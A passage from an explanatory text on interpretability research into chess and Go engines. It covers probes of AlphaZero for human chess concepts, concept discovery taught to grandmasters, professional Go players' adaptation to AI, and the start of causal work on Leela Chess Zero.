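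The search itself is still readable, and users still see the line of play that the program expects, with a score at each depth. But the search was never easy to follow in detail. On the fastest hardware it examines over 500 million positions a second. It also discards more than 90 per cent of moves, which is why Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would find. The classical terms explained the score of one position at a time. A user who wanted to know why Stockfish had preferred one move to another could play through both expected lines and compare the thirteen terms at the end of each. With the neural network, the user can compare only the total scores and the values of the pieces.

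## Looking for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Linear probes recovered some of Stockfish's old hand-written terms from its neural network, but those terms may have shaped the chess engine scores that the network learned from. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess from its own games, without human games or a definition of king safety. If its network still contains such concepts, people can partly explain a system whose designers supplied almost no chess knowledge.

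*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) was the first direct test for human chess concepts inside the system. Most of the team worked at DeepMind or Google, and one co-author was Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. A revised version (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

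It was hard to predict whether AlphaZero would contain human chess concepts. Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, such as units in an image classifier that respond to mountain tops or snow, and sentence structure in language models. But those networks had learned from pictures and text that people made, and people had chosen the classifier's categories. None of the networks that McGrath and colleagues cite was better than humans at its task. Perhaps networks hold human concepts only when they can copy them from human data, or only while they are relatively weak. AlphaZero learned without human data, and with its search it played far better than any person.

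### Turning a concept into a number

A concept in this study is any function that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are counts, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or scores that can take any value.

The team took 93 of these functions from Stockfish 8's evaluation. That evaluation has twelve terms and a total, and it calculates most of them separately for each side and for different phases of the game. The team wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for simpler features such as forks, pins and doubled pawns. They chose Stockfish 8 over later versions because chess analysts had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail.

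Stockfish's developers wrote the terms to win games, but the terms are also useful as definitions of chess concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of another chess network, uses them in the same way. Researchers need only the definitions, so it doesn't matter how well Stockfish 8 played.

The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, the team sampled up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it. They used the same human positions throughout, so changes in the results could not come from AlphaZero playing different kinds of games as it improved.

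### Reading a concept from 16,384 numbers

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 layers. Each layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. A linear probe tries to work out the value of a concept from the activations of a single layer:

prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here the z's are the activations, the w's are the probe's own weights, and b is a constant. This is the same kind of sum as Shannon's evaluation function, with activations in place of queens and pawns. AlphaZero's weights stay fixed while the probe learns. Its training looks for the values of w and b that minimise

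average of (prediction − true value)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The probe is therefore "sparse", meaning it relies on a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the probe's weighted sum into a probability.

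The probe has to be simple. A powerful one could use the locations of the pieces to compute whether a king was safe, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero.

McGrath and colleagues scored the probes on the test positions with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the concept's average)

A probe's score, r², is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the average. Suppose a concept has the values −1, 0 and 1 in three positions, and the probe predicts −0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The squared errors add up to 0.14, and the squared differences between the concept's values and their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.14/2 = 0.93. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect record gives 1.

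A high probe score doesn't by itself show that AlphaZero learned a concept, because the board already contains all the information needed to calculate it. A network can't add information about the position, but it can make that information easier for a probe to extract. So the team also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network with random weights. Only a score above both baselines is evidence that AlphaZero learned something relevant to the concept. As a further check, the team trained probes to predict random values, and these scored zero everywhere.

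Material shows why the baselines matter. A probe could read each side's material from the raw board, regardless of training. But it could read the difference in material between the two sides only after the network was trained, and it did so better in deeper layers. The probe could have calculated this difference from the raw board, but that takes more weights than the penalty allows. The trained network therefore seems to contain a compact measure of who is ahead in material.

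### What, when and where

The team trained a separate probe for every concept at every layer, at many points in a training run of one million steps. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface over layer and training time, and called this a what–when–where plot.

Probes predicted Stockfish's total score surprisingly well. After ten layers, r² was very low at the start of training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards, and levelled off at about 128,000. Probes also predicted with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. This concept depends on what the opponent could do next, so the network appears to compute at least one move ahead before any search begins.

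One of the poorly recovered concepts was the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. Chess players care about this number because such pawns get in the bishop's way. Accuracy was low even at the best layer and point in training, and for a few other concepts it stayed near zero throughout. The text of the study gives an exact figure only for the total score, and the other results appear only in plots.

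Linear probes began to detect many concepts at around 32,000 training steps. In the trained network, probe accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then stayed level. For a few concepts, including threats and material imbalance, it peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so probing only the last layer would have missed them. The later layers may discard this information after using it, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

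McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run with different random starting weights and got very similar plots. Outsiders could not check this because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, instead applied the same method to networks from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project. They tested eight concepts at twelve points in training and described a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. These networks first learned to represent whether the king was in check, and soon after, whether either queen was under attack. The findings therefore don't depend on a single training run or on DeepMind's software, although both projects used almost the same network design.

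### Material first, king safety later

Finding a concept in the activations doesn't establish whether it has anything to do with AlphaZero's judgement of a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the network's value output, its estimate of the result, from the concepts alone:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are concept values, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, the same range as the network's value.

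"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. As AlphaZero trained, the weights for the pieces, measured in pawns, approached the conventional values that beginners learn. AlphaZero had no access to these values and learned from the results of its games that a rook is worth more than a bishop.

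Next they used six of Stockfish's terms to predict the network's value. Material became predictive early, while king safety, mobility and threats became important only from about 32,000 training steps, when probes also started to find many concepts in the activations. The result for the space term is less settled. It emerged late in the 2021 version, but in the 2022 version, which averaged over three training runs, space and material were the first two terms to have a detectable effect.

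Human beginners also learn the value of the pieces before they learn to judge an attack. This order may come partly from the game itself, since a player who doesn't know that a queen is valuable can hardly tell whether an attack is worth giving one up.

### Five centuries of openings

If chess had one natural order of discovery, AlphaZero's choice of openings might have followed human history. The team compared the two using recorded games going back to the fifteenth century. They measured variety in bits, where a choice among n equally likely moves has log₂ n bits:

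| First move by White | Bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero's network before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero's network after training | 2.86 | 7.3 |

Human players at first overwhelmingly preferred to open by advancing the king's pawn two squares and gradually accepted alternatives, while AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them down. However, the human records from 1400 to 1800 cover only 135 games, mostly by relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes games from the very start of its training. Random noise in that training also helped keep unusual moves in its games. The contrast may therefore have more to do with how the two sets of games were produced than with differences in how people and networks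 understand chess.

AlphaZero also learned openings suddenly. For the first 25,000 steps, its network gave all first moves roughly equal probability. By 60,000 steps it had settled on many of the standard openings. This happened just after it learned the value of material, and around the time many other concepts became detectable in the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed these concepts before it could recognise a good opening. This is plausible, but the timing alone cannot confirm it.

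Different training runs sometimes settled on different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main third moves are to bring out a knight (the Berlin defence) or to advance the a-pawn one square. Many experts now consider them equally good. In four training runs, the network gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 5.5, 92.8, 88.9 and 7.7 per cent, and the pawn move 89.2, 2.0, 4.6 and 85.8 per cent. The network's strong preference depended on the random numbers at the start of training, so the second run alone would not show that the Berlin defence is clearly better. The concepts were much more stable between runs than the choice between these two moves.

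### What Kramnik saw in the games

Kramnik studied the same question as a chess player. The team had versions of AlphaZero from different points in training play each other. Before he had seen the other results, they showed him 100 games from each pairing and asked him, in effect, what the stronger version had learned.

The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games. Kramnik thought the earlier version valued the pieces only crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges. The version from 64,000 steps then beat the one from 32,000 with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. He saw the main difference in king safety, where the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. The version from 128,000 steps beat the one from 64,000 with 52 wins and 8 losses. The published figures include only 20 draws, so 20 of the 100 games are unaccounted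 for. The stronger version was better at telling which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrifice, defend and win with the extra material.

In Kramnik's account, AlphaZero learned about material before king safety, which matches the order found with the probes and the value predictions. He was a co-author and only one judge, but he formed his view from the games, without access to the activations.

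Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win material, before it learned long-term planning. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had versions from different points in training play 1,000 games from ten sharp, tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. They call this circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's idea, but it may be weaker than that. If tactics came first, quiet play should have begun to catch up in the second period, but tactical play again improved more. Quiet openings also produce more draws, which makes any difference in strength look smaller.

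### Does the network use the concepts?

A probe detects a correlation, so the activations it reads might play no part in the choice of move, or might represent something else that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results include a likely example. Material imbalance was readable from the early layers but not from the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's value.

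They reply that most of the other terms did help predict the value, starting around the time they became readable. This makes it more likely that the network uses them, but it is still a correlation. A real test would change one concept and observe the effect, which is difficult in chess. If a queen is under attack but cannot move because it is shielding its king, taking the queen out of danger would expose the king to check, so the researcher would remove one concept but introduce another. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce. Researchers have since made such changes in Leela Chess Zero.

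Studying which moves the network prefers gets a little closer to its behaviour without an intervention. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calculates how much a concept would change on average under the move probabilities implied by each layer of a chess network. For instance, if a layer split its probability equally between a move that raises mobility by 0.4 and one that lowers it by 0.2, the expected change would be +0.1. This measures which concepts a layer's choices favour, though a move can raise mobility without having been chosen for that reason.

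A study of the board game Hex, done at the same time as the AlphaZero work, tested whether a program could act on concepts as well as represent them. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on six-sided cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite edges of the board. New players soon learn the "bridge", a pair of their own stones with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the opponent can't break the link.

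In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. They probed its network for nine concepts and compared each result with a control in which they had moved every cell to a different place. The shuffled boards held the same information but made no sense as Hex positions. They also built 100 test boards for each concept. On most of these, the program would win if it made the moves the concept required and lose otherwise.

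By the end of training, the program could use every concept that helps to connect stones. It did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It should never play there, but did in about a quarter of the tests. Its network also represented concepts involving dead cells less well. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a wasted move doesn't hurt the program if it is going to win anyway. Thompson's endgame program gave away pieces in drawn positions for much the same reason. A program may therefore not learn a concept that is correct and useful to people if the concept doesn't improve its results.

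The program's results on the test boards improved before the probes started to find the concepts. This fits how such programs learn, because the search finds good moves first and the network is then trained to imitate the search. It also shows a limit of the AlphaZero study, which examined the network without its search. At some points in training, the full program may have been using concepts that no probe of the network could have found.

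The Hex tests do not connect a particular representation to a particular move. Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not check whether the program misplayed a bridge on the same boards where its network failed to represent one. All their tests of connecting concepts also required the program to block an opponent who was about to win, so it might have passed some of them through a more general skill at blocking wins.

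### What the probes missed

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's total score unexplained, and r² was lower for many other concepts. A sceptic could say that AlphaZero represents something only loosely related to the human concepts.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the probes. Suppose part of a layer marks the square of any enemy queen that the player can capture. A queen could be on any of 64 squares, but a sparse probe may only give weight to the squares where captures are most common. It would then miss captures on the other squares, even though the layer marks those too. This may affect concepts that involve pawns most, because there are so many pawns on the board.

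Other errors may occur because AlphaZero evaluates positions differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's "threats" term, for example, combines a list of threats with its developers' view of how serious each one is. If AlphaZero detected every threat but weighed them differently, the probe would still get a low score. Probes had more success with specific threats, such as whether a player could capture the queen, than with the combined term.

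The team found a clear case of this in the largest errors for the total score. In twelve of these positions, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Many were in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore the capture because its search always follows such exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the capture into account. The errors revealed a difference between the programs that nobody had set out to measure. The team had picked this concept, layer and point in training in advance rather than searching for a good example.

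These replies are reasonable, but they make the method harder to refute. If a low score can mean that the probe was too simple or that the network disagrees with Stockfish, it is no longer good evidence that a concept is absent. McGrath and colleagues accept that no particular r² value separates present concepts from absent ones.

### Unfamiliar starting positions

Probes trained and tested on ordinary games also can't show how general a concept is. A network might represent a strong knight in the usual places but not elsewhere. One way to check is to use Chess960, which has the rules of ordinary chess but starts with the pieces behind the pawns in a random order, so memorised openings are useless.

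Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used it to study a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had trained this network on positions from ten million human games, unlike AlphaZero, with Stockfish 16's score for every legal move. It plays without search and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Lomasov and colleagues report that it becomes much weaker in Chess960, but give no measured rating.

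They took positions that illustrate six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, from a standard test collection. Experts then labelled 240 Chess960 positions with the same concepts. The best of three kinds of probe, trained on ordinary positions, was 77 to 86 per cent accurate on new ordinary positions. Its accuracy was 4 to 11 percentage points lower on Chess960 positions. For knight outposts, it fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. Most of these drops are smaller than the "10-20%" reported in the paper's abstract.

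Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks a real understanding of the concepts. The loss of playing strength fits this, but accuracy may have dropped because the probe, rather than the network, learned features typical of ordinary positions. Training probes on Chess960 alone should distinguish between these explanations, and those probes also did worse than the ones for ordinary chess. However, they had only 40 training examples of each concept, which could explain the worse results.

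Accuracy also fell with depth, from often 80 to 85 per cent in the early layers to typically 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". In AlphaZero, most concepts stayed readable after the middle of the network, though some declined. The two networks differ in design, training and the concepts tested, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference. In both, though, human concepts describe the earlier layers best, and the final choice of move takes place in the later ones.

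### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the study a significant improvement but warns that the approach may be hard to extend to subjects where nobody can write reliable definitions as code. Chess has unusually many such definitions because of decades of work on engines like Stockfish.

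This limits how much probes can narrow the explanation gap. Probes run automatically, and they can help explain a network even when its designers wrote no chess knowledge into it. But the list of concepts to probe for grows only as fast as people's understanding of chess. The more a program's strength comes from ideas that people lack, the less of that strength the list will cover.

McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to find concepts without a list. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the 256 activations on each square as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They extracted 36 patterns from each of the 20 layers, 720 in all, and drew them on the board to see what they might mean. One pattern in the third layer seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Another, in the first layer, marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and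 a pattern in the third layer covered the opponent's full diagonals. The longer reach in the third layer makes sense because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop across the board.

A pattern in layer 18 appeared to mark good squares to move to, but the team put a question mark after that description. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some may be artefacts of the method, some may be too complex to recognise without first understanding the earlier layers, and some could be chess ideas that people do not have yet. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find such ideas.

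## Teaching AlphaZero's own concepts to grandmasters

A probe needs a definition, so it can't find a chess idea that people don't already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas by extracting candidate concepts from AlphaZero's network without a predefined list. They kept the concepts that another network could learn and tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best chess players. The revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

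The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant to it. It assumes that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. This direction, called a concept vector, is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. As with a linear probe, the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. But a probe learns its weights from labelled positions, and people can't label positions for a concept they don't know.

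### Comparing the chosen line with a rejected one

The researchers replaced the labels with AlphaZero's choice of moves. They searched its games for positions where it and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, chose different moves. Such a difference suggests that the choice depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search and kept two lines of play, the one it chose and one it had examined but rated lower. If there was a reason for the preference, something, such as the activity of White's pieces, should be more present along the chosen line than along the rejected one. If the plan worked by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, that thing should be less present along the chosen line. The researchers ignored pairs that the search rated about equally, because the choice might have been arbitrary.

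Write z⁺ₜ for a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for its activations after t moves of the rejected one. The method looks for the vector v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to the condition

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

Suppose a layer had only three activations. After the first move, they are (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) on the rejected one. After the second, they are (4, 0, 5) and (2, 3, 5). The vector (1, 0, 0) meets the condition because its dot product is higher on the chosen line after both moves, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The vector (0, 0, 1) fails because it gives 2 against 4 after the first move. A vector of zeros would also meet this form of the condition and would be the smallest of all, so a working version has to require some minimum difference between the lines.

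In a layer with 16,384 activations, a huge number of vectors could fit a single pair of lines. The researchers therefore added rejected lines that branch off after one move of the chosen line, after two, and so on, and required one vector to satisfy all the comparisons. They minimised the total size of the vector's weights, which favours a vector that relies on few activations. The problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

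Unlike the probing study, this method uses AlphaZero's search to pick out the concept, which suits ideas that only become visible over several moves.

Schut and colleagues chose which layers to use by running positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting the independent directions that the activations covered. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. On the raw board, the human games covered slightly more, 730 to 728, so a greater variety of positions does not explain the gap. The researchers take the gap as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The sign is a rough one, because the network trained on AlphaZero's games and its activations may distinguish more finely between positions like those. The researchers looked for new concepts in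 this layer and in a later one that helps to produce the move probabilities.

### Filtering for what can be taught and what is new

Many of the resulting vectors describe familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the researchers filtered them, first by testing whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities hold. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. The researchers trained it on some prototypes to match the finished program's move probabilities and tested it on the rest.

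A weak student might improve by copying any strong moves, so the researchers also trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first student played new prototypes as well as AlphaZero did after a further 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But training on prototypes also improved play in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of what the student learned was not specific to the concept.

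In the published examples, the student was taken from 16,000 steps into training. If that training run resembled those in the probing study, the student was at the stage where Kramnik thought AlphaZero valued the pieces only crudely. Such a student has far more to learn than a grandmaster, so a concept that passes the filter may not be useful to a grandmaster.

The second filter is for novelty. The researchers derived one set of basic patterns from the activations for human games and another from those for AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt each concept vector as closely as possible from a limited number of patterns from each set. The novelty score is

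‖v − best fit from human patterns‖² − ‖v − best fit from AlphaZero patterns‖²

If the squared error is 0.30 with the human patterns and 0.22 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.08, and the vector fits AlphaZero's games better. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This test compares two collections of games, so an idea that strong players know but seldom use could pass.

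The teaching filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

### Four champions and about a hundred puzzles

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the Lichess blog. Schut and colleagues describe all four as former or current world champions, a description that includes holders of women's and blitz titles. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's play because he had co-authored the probing study.

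Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines that AlphaZero preferred.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase. They counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer agreed with AlphaZero's solution. The players also summarised their thinking in each phase. The researchers did not tell them which puzzles belonged together or explain the concepts in words.

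The published scores are anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though they still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two.

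### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop on move 9. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so the only difference from the grandmaster's line is that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7.

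That difference matters four moves later. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves the other knight to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. White captures the knight anyway, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen mainly for a knight and a bishop, which are worth three points less. White is still better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7.

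In another, quite different-looking puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves White's queen to d2 on move 21 to prepare a later pawn advance to b4, next to White's own king. The grandmaster missed this move as well. After seeing the solution, the player called it "a useful move" because it stopped a black knight from reaching e4 and protected a pawn, but said that the b4 advance was "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

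Schut and colleagues suggest that the bishop move and the queen move both exploit tactical weaknesses for long-term goals and improve the placement of White's pieces, but they admit that it isn't clear what makes this a distinct concept. They also compared the vector with known concepts and found links to White's space and to recaptures. These descriptions are too vague for anyone to decide whether the concept applies to a new position. Roycroft had to notice for himself which positions in an endgame table belonged together, whereas the concept vector groups positions automatically. Someone still has to work out what the positions in the group have in common.

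The Lichess post questions whether the players lacked a concept. It argues that players often know an idea and see that it is possible, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. Provoking a pawn weakness is an old idea. The grandmaster may have passed over the bishop move only because the queen sacrifice that justifies it was too hard to see, in which case AlphaZero's advantage was in calculation.

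The improvement on new puzzles counts somewhat against this, because studying the answers to one set of positions should not make anyone much better at calculating in another. But the players may have learned only the useful habit of calculating lines they would normally dismiss at once, such as those that give up a queen, and not a specific concept.

### How much the scores can support

The study had no control group, so it is difficult to tell whether the players learned a concept or learned what kind of answer to expect. By the third phase, they had seen a dozen or more puzzles in which the right move was often quiet and strange, and they might have improved just by looking for more moves like that. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players could have been primed, but think this is less likely with people who routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

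The study could have tested this with the same comparison it used for the student network, by having some players study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the test on the concept. If those players had improved as much as the others, the concept vectors would have added nothing. This possibility should be taken seriously because the student network improved generally after training on prototypes.

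The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept in the third phase, with a published standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small to fit the published counts. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of eleven puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but this treats the results for the thirteen concepts as independent, when they came from only four players. One player accounted for five of the eleven extra solutions.

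Schut and colleagues call their results only a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions will need a larger study. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the teaching phase, so that the players can find out why it rejected those moves.

The study is evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but even a much larger study of this design could not measure how much is beyond them, because the players only see concepts that have passed the teaching filter. Some of the discarded 97.6 per cent were probably noise or applied to a single position. Others may have been important ideas that were too hard to teach, and the published results don't separate the two groups. The method also misses any concept that the network does not represent as a single direction, and it looks for one concept per plan when a plan may combine several.

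### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players, and over years instead of one course of puzzles. Professionals could study AlphaGo's games from 2016, and in February 2017 they got access to a strong program, Leela. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 749,190 professional moves with a program's preferred ones. After Leela's release, players chose better moves, especially early in the game, and made fewer and smaller errors. Young players improved more than older ones. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on how AI has changed elite play, reports that decision quality had been fairly stable until then, but rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years.

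The broadest analysis covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each one, researchers compared a program's estimate of the player's winning chances after the actual move with its estimate after the move it would have chosen. If the estimates were 49 and 52 per cent, the player's decision fell short by three points. The researchers also identified moves that had not appeared earlier in the recorded games. After AlphaGo, decisions improved and new moves became more common. *Computers and chess masters* adds that new moves were now associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites the same research for a "remarkable increase in opening innovation" between 2018 and 2021.

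Go players in the Korean army provide a rough control for anything else that might have changed in 2017. They had no access to the new programs, and according to *Computers and chess masters*, they did not improve significantly while their peers did. Although a smaller group can fail to reach significance by chance, this comparison makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

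Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves and found that professional Go players began to learn from AI once they could observe its reasoning processes, and not just its moves. "Reasoning" here means the winning chances and expected lines of play that Go programs display, without any explanation in words. These lines are much like the ones that the four grandmasters studied.

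### Reasons or copied moves

Players can make better and newer moves without understanding anything new, because a move that no person had ever played may be one that a program recommended during preparation. Agreement between professionals and programs has risen steeply since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* hypothesizes that people are copying the machines' solutions. It also notes that human play had already been moving closer to a modern program's choices over 300 years of recorded games, so not all of the agreement comes from copying.

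The best evidence about copying comes from the corners of the board, where players have developed standard sequences over centuries. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied these sequences in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The pattern that became the most popular had hardly ever appeared before 2017, but its share rose to 18.7 per cent, and the old favourites quickly went out of use.

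Variety fell at the same time. The four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose as high as 37 per cent, as one would expect if everyone was consulting the same source. Players also spent less time on the standard patterns, which they could memorise and play quickly without knowing why the moves were good, and more on later stages of the game, where they could not prepare with a program.

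Choi and colleagues instead think that players need to understand a pattern to use it. The programs cannot explain why one pattern is better than another. The strongest players should therefore benefit most, because they can work out what a suggestion means and how to continue. The results fit this explanation. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. But top players may also prepare more thoroughly, and thorough copying would produce the same difference. A better test would be to have an opponent leave the pattern on the fifth move and see whether the player could punish a mistake that no program had shown them.

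Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran an experiment that comes closer to separating learning the reasons for a strategy from copying it. Its 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses at first to reach the most valuable links. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 people in fifteen groups without machines discovered this strategy. A learning program found it in less than five minutes.

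In fifteen other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. People in each later generation could watch a player from the previous generation, and most chose the one with the highest score. In nine of these groups, people were still using the machines' strategy in the fifth and last generation. The networks were new to them, so they could not have just copied the moves. In each generation, about 30 to 50 per cent of the people in the fifteen groups also described the strategy in writing, although they had learned it only from watching examples.

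People can therefore work out a machine's reason from its behaviour and pass it on, at least when the reason is as short as "accept losses early". In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, machines had less lasting influence when their strategies were difficult to learn. The idea behind AlphaZero's bishop and queen moves may be one such strategy. The grandmaster who studied it got better at finding the moves, but neither the player nor the researchers could state the idea in a sentence.

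## Tracing how Leela Chess Zero chooses a move

Researchers have used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, but probes can't show whether a network uses those concepts to choose a move. Testing that requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the move changes. Most of these experiments use the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) because anyone can download its weights.

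Leela is also among the strongest engines in the world. According to *Chessformer*, versions with the newer networks beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine knockout and won two other tournaments with about 40 entrants each.

### One token per square

Leela's newer networks are transformers. A transformer language model divides text into pieces called tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each one. Leela's transformer treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. The activations for the square h4 mostly hold information related to h4, so researchers know where to look for it.

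The network in most of these studies has 109 million weights and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between squares. It consists of 24 "heads", and each head gives every pair of squares a score s for how much the first should take from the second. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to one for each receiving square:

weight of square j for square i = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (sum of e^(sᵢₖ) over all squares k)

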